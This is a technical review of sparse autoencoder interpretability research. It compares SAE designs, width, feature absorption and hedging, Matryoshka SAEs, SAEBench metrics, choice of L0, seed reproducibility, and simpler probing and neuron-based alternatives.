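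But 640 active latents are more than a person would want to read for each token. Reconstruction also becomes easy when the number of active latents is close to the number of dimensions in the activations, as it is here for a small model. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, and at an L0 of about 640 every thresholded SAE in the suite recovers 99.9% of the loss. At that point, large percentage differences in error may have almost no effect on the language model's predictions.

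### Learning the activation function

The ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU rules all come from people, but training can also find a rule. Yin and colleagues replaced the encoder's fixed activation function, which turns each latent's measurement into its strength, with an adjustable curve:

z = C_out · max(0, P(u / C_in) / Q(u / C_in))

Here u is the measurement, and P and Q are polynomials of degree 9 and 8, respectively. A ratio of polynomials, called a rational function, can closely approximate a sudden jump. By design, Q is never less than 1, which prevents division by zero. All latents share the same curve, so the design adds only 18 coefficients and the two scales C_in and C_out to the whole SAE.

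Yin and colleagues start from a trained SAE, which they call the teacher. They copy its weights, set the curve to imitate its activation function, and then train all the parameters for another 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the teacher's original training. A penalty keeps L0 close to the teacher's. A training run took 17 minutes on Pythia and 22 minutes on Gemma with one consumer graphics card, although reaching the right L0 could take up to three repeats.

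For a ReLU teacher, P/Q can equal its input. The new SAE then starts fine-tuning identical to the teacher, so the best rational SAE can't be worse than the best ReLU SAE. We can't infer from this how much better it will be.

On Pythia, fine-tuning an SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 120 lowered its error from 2.60 to 1.69, a 35% reduction. This took 20 extra parameters and a short training run. A ReLU SAE with 16 times as many latents (65,536) and nearly the same L0 had an error of 2.18, a reduction of only 16%.

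To find out how much of the improvement came from the extra training, Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure with the curve frozen as a ReLU. The error fell only to 2.54, so the learned curve accounted for 93% of the improvement. The learned curve also helped revive dead latents, raising the share of live latents from 76% to almost 100%, compared with 80% when the curve was frozen, although both runs used an extra loss to revive them.

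The rational SAE's learned curve developed a smooth jump near zero, much like the one built into thresholded SAEs such as JumpReLU, so latents turn on at a substantial strength instead of rising slowly from zero. The rational SAE closed about 80% of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK on Pythia at target L0 values of 40 and 80. This suggests that most of TopK's advantage over ReLU comes from how latents turn on.

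Thresholded teachers gained much less. On Pythia with 4,096 latents and an L0 near 160, the error fell from 1.34 to 1.31 for JumpReLU and from 1.30 to 1.24 for TopK. If width helps as much at this L0 as it does at 40, these gains match those from making the SAE about 20% and 40% wider, respectively. On Gemma, the error fell for all 18 ReLU teachers but for only 27 of the 36 thresholded ones. It rose slightly for seven of the others.

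On Pythia, the reduction was largest for the ReLU teachers with the highest L0. It was 75% with 16,384 latents, where the teacher's L0 was 501, and 87% with 65,536 latents. On Gemma, the error of a ReLU teacher with an L0 of 1,272 fell by 69%. Both of these L0 values are more than half the number of dimensions in the respective model's activations.

The error of a ReLU SAE on GPT-2 small improved by only 3%, even though its L0 of 51 was in the usual range. Joseph Bloom had trained this SAE separately, and all of its latents were alive. Some of the much larger gain on the other two models may therefore reflect weaknesses in how their ReLU SAEs were trained. The new curve still reduced the damage to GPT-2's predictions by 29%, so it helped more than the small change in error suggests.

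Karvonen and colleagues changed how they trained their ReLU baseline after the first release of their benchmark, and later concluded that a high share of dead latents had probably distorted one of the original ReLU scores. The ReLU SAEs in the calculations above were trained with the improved method, but in many of them about a quarter of the latents were still dead.

### Making width cheaper

A design can also help by making each latent cheaper to train. Mixture-of-experts language models save compute by using only some of their parameters on each token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to SAEs. A Switch SAE divides its dictionary among several small TopK SAEs, called experts, and uses only one of them for each activation:

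1. A small network called the router gives each expert a probability, based on the activation.
2. The expert with the highest probability computes its measurements and keeps the k largest.
3. The decoder multiplies that expert's reconstruction by its probability. This gives the router a gradient, so it can learn which expert to choose.

An additional loss term encourages the router to use all the experts equally often. Without this term, a few experts might handle most activations while the others learn little.

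Mudide and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with about 820 million tokens. In one comparison, every SAE had 24,576 latents, which the Switch SAEs divided among 16 to 128 experts. With 128 experts, each activation goes to one expert with 192 latents. The router computes 128 dot products to choose the expert and the encoder computes another 192, for a total of 320 instead of 24,576, about 77 times fewer.

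At this same width, Switch SAEs had somewhat higher error than TopK SAEs but were mostly better than Gated and ReLU SAEs. Their width-equivalent gain over TopK is therefore less than one. However, they take far less compute to train.

In the other comparison, the researchers kept the compute per activation roughly constant. Each expert had 24,576 latents, so a Switch SAE with eight experts had 196,608 in total. These SAEs had lower error than TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs at every L0 tested, and the error kept falling as the researchers added experts. In separate runs with k = 32, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute.

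Switch SAEs waste part of their extra width because different experts learn the same features. A feature such as being in French can occur alongside many others, so no division of the dictionary keeps it within one expert. In Switch SAEs with 24,576 latents, 5% to 10% of the latents had a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with essentially none in TopK SAEs. Duplication increased with the number of experts and decreased at higher L0.

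At equal width, the disadvantage of Switch SAEs shrank as the SAEs grew, which makes routing most attractive for very wide dictionaries. Mudide and colleagues also tested Switch SAEs elsewhere in GPT-2 small and on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Routing worked well on the residual stream but less well on the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

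## Does width or design do more for the features themselves?

Widening an ordinary SAE makes individual latents easier to describe but makes the general ones less reliable. Changing the training objective has done more to address this reliability problem than changing the width. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE cut a common measure of the problem from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell only from 72% to 70%.

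### How general latents get holes

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two perpendicular directions of length one. The word "snake" always starts with S, so its activation is the sum of the two. An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active latents on "snake" | Sum of strengths | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
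| A "snake" latent that includes the S direction | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The merged latent points halfway between the "starts with S" and "snake" directions. On "snake", it replaces two active latents with one, provided that the "starts with S" latent does not activate. This reduces both L1 and L0 penalties. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but merging lets them use another latent, which can lower the reconstruction error.

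*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this failure "feature absorption". The general latent looks like a reliable detector because it still activates on "sun", "street" and most other S words, but it doesn't activate on "snake".

Feature splitting is a milder problem, in which several narrower latents replace the general one. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for capital and lower-case L. Someone looking for all words with L can use both, but when a general latent fails to activate on some of those words, there is no sign of which ones it misses.

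Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in an SAE with four latents trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first did. The first latent kept the right direction but stopped activating whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of both features. The SAE had a latent for every feature, so a lack of width can't explain the first latent's failure to activate.

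In a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, one latent activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. The "short" latent's alignment with the S direction is about a fifth of the general latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

To test whether the language model uses this contribution, the researchers set the "short" latent to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter. The model's preference for the answer S dropped sharply. Zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect once they had removed the S direction from it.

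### Why a wider dictionary has more holes

An SAE's "starts with S" latent can fail to activate on "snake" only if another latent activates there and can carry the S direction. A narrow SAE has few latents for single words, so its "starts with S" latent has to cover most words that start with S. A wider SAE adds latents for rarer and more specific features, and each of these can activate in place of a more general latent in some cases.

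Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one activated on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. Someone reading the general latent could no longer tell that the language model treats Lily as a girl's name.

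Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs. They also found it in ReLU and TopK SAEs they trained on other language models. They probably undercounted it, since they included a case only if the general latent did not activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaced it.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but causes other errors. At low L0, the first-letter latents missed many words but were usually right when they activated. At high L0, they caught more words but also activated on wrong ones. No SAE matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations.

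Sparsity causes splitting, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that features with two or more dimensions also lead to it, because each latent has only one direction.

### How Matryoshka SAEs keep general latents general

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. In the version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, each training step works as follows:

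1. The encoder chooses the active latents with the BatchTopK rule.
2. The decoder makes five reconstructions, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all 65,536.
3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions, plus the usual AuxK term for dead latents:

Loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + AuxK term

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the five values of m. The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while the last 34,816 affect only one. With only 2,048 latents, the smallest dictionary reconstructs more by covering broad features such as "starts with S" than by covering single words.

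The summed loss also penalizes holes. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "snake" latent is among the last 34,816. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "snake", the first four reconstructions all lack the S direction, and each has an extra squared error of 1. The hole still frees one active latent, but using that latent elsewhere would have to reduce the summed loss by more than 4 to outweigh the penalty. In an ordinary SAE, any reduction would be enough.

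This protection works only when the general and specific latents enter at different stages. If both are among the first 2,048, every reconstruction can use both, and the loss penalizes absorption no more than before.

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka with BatchTopK at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40, using the same 500 million training tokens:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
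| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

An absorption score of 0.49 means that more specific latents had taken over roughly half of what the first-letter latents should represent.

Unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30%. That is roughly the effect of shrinking the dictionary by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, judging by how much extra width helps TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on this model. At higher L0, the Matryoshka SAEs preserved the language model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK did.

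The extra training time could instead be used to train a BatchTopK SAE that is 50% wider. At the same rate, the added width would lower error by about 5% but would probably increase absorption.

In shorter runs of 200 million tokens, Bussmann and colleagues varied the number and weights of the nested dictionaries. With three dictionaries instead of five, the SAE recovered more of the loss but had more absorption. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but loss recovered and automated interpretability got much worse. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight reduced the damage to predictions to BatchTopK's level, but again increased absorption.

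Matryoshka latents also share less content than BatchTopK latents. To measure this, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, a smaller SAE that takes the first SAE's dictionary directions as inputs. If it can rebuild those directions from a few shared parts, many latents are mixtures. For SAEs with 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 42% in Matryoshka's. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalizes latents during training if a meta-SAE can break them down.

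Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on a model trained to play chess, where the board state provides known features to look for. They performed about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

### The objection from feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE too narrow to have a separate latent for each of two correlated features mixes part of one feature into the latent for the other.

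Suppose an SAE has only one latent. The feature "starts with S" occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with "snake" on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the S direction, the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing "snake" part. Turning the latent 17 degrees towards "snake" lowers the error to 0.07, but the latent then adds a little "snake" to the reconstruction of every S word.

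Reconstruction error causes hedging, while the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent hedging here, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. Extra width reduces hedging but encourages absorption, so changing the width alone doesn't fix both.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same tokens, then compared the directions of the original latents in the two SAEs. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the shift they would expect along random directions.

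On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe at widths of 4,096 and below. It decreased as SAEs got wider but had not disappeared at 65,536 latents. In one case, a single added latent came to represent CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most represented the "rel" attribute, which web pages use when linking to stylesheets and other files.

Hedging is a problem for Matryoshka SAEs because their smallest dictionary has to reconstruct activations on its own, as a narrow SAE would. Nesting reduces absorption but risks more hedging.

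Hedging makes the general latent respond more to the specific feature, while absorption makes it respond less, so the two effects can partly cancel. To make use of this, Chanin and colleagues proposed a "balance" Matryoshka SAE, which gives each nested dictionary an adjustable weight in the loss. On artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result.

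On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. On average over ten SAEs, this weighting gave better results than ordinary SAEs and equally weighted Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting and on two tests of how well latents isolate concepts, and absorption stayed low. But on a third test, the removal of spurious correlations, higher weights on the small dictionaries worked better, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

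Bussmann and colleagues also found that lowering those weights made the removal of spurious correlations worse. Part of the benefit Chanin and colleagues saw may come from their choice of sizes. Their smallest dictionary had 128 latents instead of 2,048, so hedging probably affected it more. They also showed that one set of weights can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

### What SAEBench measures

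Karvonen and colleagues score SAEs on eight metrics, most of which don't depend directly on reconstruction:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept such as a profession |
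| Absorption | How much of a first-letter feature other latents have taken over |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one concept affects only the classifier for that concept |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing its language from French |
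| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact |

As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for automated interpretability and loss recovered generally improved for all seven designs. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. The removal of spurious correlations also got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka.

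On the test for spurious correlations, designs without nesting did worse as they got wider, and this was still true when Karvonen and colleagues deleted other numbers of latents, from 5 to 500, instead of 20. The result at 20 alone could have been an artefact of the test, because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller fraction of a wide SAE than of a narrow one.

The widest SAEs had the fewest training tokens per latent, but training them longer probably wouldn't remove their absorption. In experiments by Ghosh and Mathai and by Koriagin and colleagues, more training data tended to increase absorption.

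At 65,000 latents and L0 values of 40 to 200, Matryoshka led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, RAVEL and sparse probing. Its lead on sparse probing was small enough that Karvonen and colleagues elsewhere call its performance only "near best". Matryoshka trailed TopK and BatchTopK on loss recovered, and above an L0 of 200 it often had no advantage.

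Karvonen and colleagues warn that Matryoshka's advantage may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. Matryoshka had no advantage in removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M. They suggest that a language model this small may represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work.

The ReLU design did worse than the others on five metrics, but it had the best score for sparse probing with a single latent, at 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. It was also competitive on unlearning. The sparse-probing result is weak evidence, because the scores were noisy and all the designs scored within a narrow range.

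ReLU autoencoders also seemed to have little absorption in the first version of the benchmark, but once the researchers trained them better, they had the most absorption of any design.

The designs that aimed at better reconstruction often scored similarly on these metrics. P-Annealing had less absorption than Gated, although Gated recovered more of the loss. Matryoshka differed most clearly from the others, and it changes what the latents have to reconstruct rather than how the encoder selects them.

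Absorption scores cover only the first letters of words, where researchers know the right answers. Latents for concepts such as deception may fail to fire when they should more often than first-letter latents do, or less often.

### The case for wider dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that wider SAEs keep the features of narrower ones and add rarer features. Many researchers believe instead that wider SAEs break features into ever smaller pieces.

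The theory assumes that every activation is a combination of at most K features, called atoms, from a fixed list of M. If the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents can rebuild every activation exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2K active latents.

A second theorem covers SAEs that are too narrow to include every atom. Suppose an SAE has n latents, K of which can be active. If its error is close enough to the lowest possible, it learns every atom that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms outside the n most common. That combined frequency falls as the SAE gets wider, so the guarantee extends to more atoms and still covers the earlier ones.

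The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of the width. SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations.

A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies and predicts that wide enough SAEs have latents for both "starts with S" and "snake". This differs from the absorption example because Peng and colleagues allow the specific feature to be stronger than the general one. In the example, both features always have a strength of 1, so one merged latent can represent them exactly.

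If "starts with S" and "snake" have strengths 2 and 1 on one input and 1 and 2 on another, a latent that points halfway between the two features' directions leaves a squared error of 0.5 on both. A hole then increases the error, and an SAE whose sparsity limit allows two active latents does better without the hole.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors for search and comparison, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs matched a direction in every wider SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

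SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For the baseline, principal component analysis, the share was never more than 15%.

The researchers also looked for latents that match known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered every level best. Some general latents got worse at middle widths before recovering. In the Gemini model, the best latent for words starting with A activated on these shares of words with particular second letters:

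| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available for the family. With one latent, the SAE learns a blend that covers every case. With a few more, each latent blends the general feature with one specific feature, so no latent covers the whole family. With enough latents, the SAE learns the general and specific features separately.

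The researchers changed k as well as width, setting it to 32 for the narrowest SAEs and 128 for the widest. When they gave the narrower SAEs k = 128 too, the general latent no longer got worse at middle widths. The holes at 2,048 latents therefore came at least partly from having too few active latents, and the recovery at 131,072 doesn't show that width alone repairs them.

Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated how a strong penalty on active latents can merge features even when there are enough latents for all of them. Suppose k related features are active at once, such as several kinds of fruit, and each has a part of length α that it doesn't share with the others. Separate latents cost a penalty of kλ. A single latent for the whole family costs only λ but leaves an error of kα². The single latent is cheaper when

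λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three active features and α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375. Zhang also calls the result absorption, but here the general feature absorbs the specific ones, whereas in the "snake" example the specific feature absorbs the general one. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the directions of general and specific words followed the order the formula predicts, including in word families Zhang had set aside for the final test.

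### A test with human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) checked SAEs against concepts that people had labelled in images. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the vision models CLIP and DINOv2.

The researchers first matched each concept with up to three latents that were active on the same images. Wider SAEs have more latents, so more matches occur by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same width.

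They then edited the images to change one thing at a time, such as giving a bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street scene. A latent that represents umbrellas should switch off when the umbrella is removed, while one that represents rainy streets may stay active even if it matches the umbrella label just as well. The score on this test was nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, whereas several existing interpretability metrics did not reliably distinguish them from trained SAEs.

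For SAEs trained on CLIP, the two tests often gave different results as width changed. On everyday scenes, all four designs matched the labels better as they got wider, levelling off at about 512 to 1,024 latents. The response to edits also improved at first, but then declined for TopK, BatchTopK and, at 4,096 latents, JumpReLU. On bird photographs, TopK matched the labels best at 2,048 latents, but its response to edits peaked at a much smaller width and then fell sharply.

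Matryoshka kept improving on the edited scenes up to 2,048 latents and then levelled off. This agrees with the evidence that nesting helps an SAE use extra width. But it scored lower overall on those edits than the other three designs.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths. Their results can't establish an upper limit on width for language-model SAEs, since their widest SAE was only as wide as the narrowest in SAEBench. Their labels also cover a limited set of concepts, so finding features that nobody labelled doesn't improve a wide SAE's score.

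### Which disagreements are about facts?

Wider SAEs can score better on automated interpretability and worse on absorption because the interpretability score can miss absorption. In SAEBench, the judge predicts only whether a latent activates somewhere in a passage. A "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "snake" will usually activate on another S word in the passage, so its description still looks right.

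The 70% of directions that persist across widths aren't evidence against absorption either. In the experiment by Chanin and colleagues with four artificial features, the general latent kept its direction perfectly but failed to activate in some cases where its feature was present. Peng and colleagues also compared activity, and found that about 60% of latents in one model and 66% in the other persisted at a correlation of at least 0.7. But for a rare feature with a constant strength, a latent could miss almost half of the feature's occurrences and still reach that correlation.

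A more substantial disagreement is whether a fixed list of atoms exists. Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones and found that the narrower dictionaries were incomplete. They also used meta-SAEs to show that latents are often mixtures of simpler parts. The first result fits the atomic theory, which predicts that narrow SAEs miss rare features. The second fits only if the mixtures disappear in wider SAEs or when more latents can be active. Finding the same latent at every width can't settle the disagreement, because a mixture of two features could also reappear at every width.

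It is also unclear whether very wide ordinary SAEs recover general features in a language model's residual stream. SAEBench found more absorption at greater widths, but it kept the number of active latents similar across widths and used no more than 65,000 latents in its main comparison. Peng and colleagues found better recovery in wider SAEs, but they increased k along with width and studied vectors for whole texts. Both results could be true, in which case ordinary SAEs may need both more width and more active latents to avoid holes, while Matryoshka SAEs already avoid most of them at an L0 of 40.

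Differences between the experiments may also explain Matryoshka's conflicting results. Its lead was clearest in language SAEs with 65,000 latents, while its low scores on edited scenes came from vision SAEs with at most 4,096. At such small widths, hedging is severe and there are fewer specific latents to cause absorption, so nesting has less absorption to reduce and can do more harm.

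## What can neither a better design nor more width fix?

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature and an encoder without shrinkage can learn the wrong directions if the researcher allows too few active latents. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different latents. Simpler methods have also beaten SAEs at several practical tasks. In November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that a language model's own neurons are readable enough to study without a learned dictionary.

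### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a given set of activations has a correct L0, and that an SAE with a lower L0 mixes features that tend to occur together. Yet researchers usually compare designs over a range of L0 values as though all of them were equally valid.

Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have a strength of 1. Each occurs alone on 10% of inputs, and they occur together on another 10%. An SAE has one latent for each feature but may use only one latent per input. If the latents match the features exactly, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.10. Turning the first latent 32 degrees towards B lowers the error to 0.04, but that latent then adds some of B to inputs that contain only A. Extra width would not solve the problem, because the SAE could reach zero error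 by using a third latent for the combination of A and B, which is not a separate feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. They generated activations from five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then trained another SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature.

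When the researchers made the shared feature tend to be absent when the others were present, the four latents took on a negative component of it instead. Many pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so this could affect many latents. For example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

In a larger test with 50 features, the true L0 was 11. An SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5 the mixing affected every latent. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore look far worse than the wrong one on a plot of the frontier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training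 will move away from it even if it starts there.

Starting training with too low an L0 can do lasting damage. The researchers trained one SAE whose L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 and another whose L0 rose from 2 to 11. Both spent the last sixth of training at 11, the correct value. The SAE that started high learned the right features, but the one that started low kept many wrong latents.

With real activations, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the dictionary itself, using the average similarity between its directions:

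c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, which raises c. The researcher trains SAEs at several L0 values and chooses the L0 with the lowest c. In the test with 50 features, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Differences in c may be harder to see on a language model, because even random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B have an average similarity of about 0.017.

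Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar patterns in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs did best on sparse probing at the L0 that their method selected. This agreement is good evidence for the method, since c doesn't use labels. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

We can be less sure that a single correct L0 exists for language models than for artificial data. The artificial activations are sums of features from a fixed list, so we can count how many are present. Real activations may also contain noise and features that vary continuously, which would make it unclear what to count.

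If the conclusion holds, it weakens comparisons based on the frontier, including the width-equivalent gains at L0 values of 40 and 80. When two designs are both below the correct L0, the one with the lower error may have a better encoder or may mix features more thoroughly, and we can't tell which from the error.

### Different latents from the same data

Chance also affects which latents an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed, the number that sets their random starting values. They paired latents one-to-one, a method Ghosh and Mathai later adopted, and found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at equal sparsity, so the design with lower error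 was less reproducible.

If SAEs on Gemma agree across seeds no better than those on Llama, the 29% of strict matches that Ghosh and Mathai found at 50 million tokens could already be near the maximum, and more data might add little. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different language models and widths.

According to Ghosh and Mathai's summary, Gerasimov and colleagues reply that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. These latents also fall into groups, each spanning a small subspace that reappears from run to run, so the SAEs learn the same subspaces but represent them with different axes.

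This can happen with just three latents. In one SAE, they point along the x, y and z axes. In another, they point along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These directions are also perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space. But no latent in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

The reply answers the worry that SAEs learn noise. Ghosh and Mathai cite further support from Lan and colleagues, who found that SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models. But the reply does not justify claims about single latents. If training could just as easily have chosen other axes, a description of one axis describes the SAE as much as the language model. These latents are better studied as a whole group.

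More data may not remove the ambiguity in a group whose axes can rotate freely. Such a group has no single best dictionary, so Ghosh and Mathai's convergence proof does not cover it.

### Simpler methods on practical tasks

If SAE latents correspond to the concepts a language model uses, they should help detect those concepts or change the model's behaviour. In 2025, several teams tested this by comparing SAEs with methods that need no dictionary.

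Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers that use SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They chose four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. A short list of meaningful latents should help most under these conditions because the classifier has less to learn. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes and picking the most promising method for each dataset did not consistently improve the results.

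In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Linear probes did better than SAEs. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

SAEs also did poorly at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts either. One of the best methods for that was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

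Part of the steering result came from how researchers chose the latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pointed out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that a latent can respond to a concept in the input without making the model write about it. When they kept only latents with a clear effect on the output, steering with the same dictionary improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods.

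A wrong L0 may explain some of the probing results too. Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used public Gemma Scope SAEs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing improves when L0 is closer to the value their method selects. A better L0 could narrow the gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes, but an ordinary probe could still use the whole activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

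In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave the example of studying how models behave when they recognize that they are being evaluated. More ambitious methods had been of no use, and the team needed only the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts.

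### Neurons instead of latents

The argument for SAEs starts from the claim that single neurons are hard to interpret. Goodfire's researchers dispute this for neurons in MLP layers, where much of a language model's computation takes place. An MLP neuron calculates one number from the activation vector, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. This makes it similar to an SAE latent, but it is already part of the language model and needs no separate training.

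In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, a model short of neurons would instead combine unrelated concepts.

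The essay also revisits a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit in 2019, now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata describes a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, so the audit counted each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that look polysemantic seem to have started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single function.

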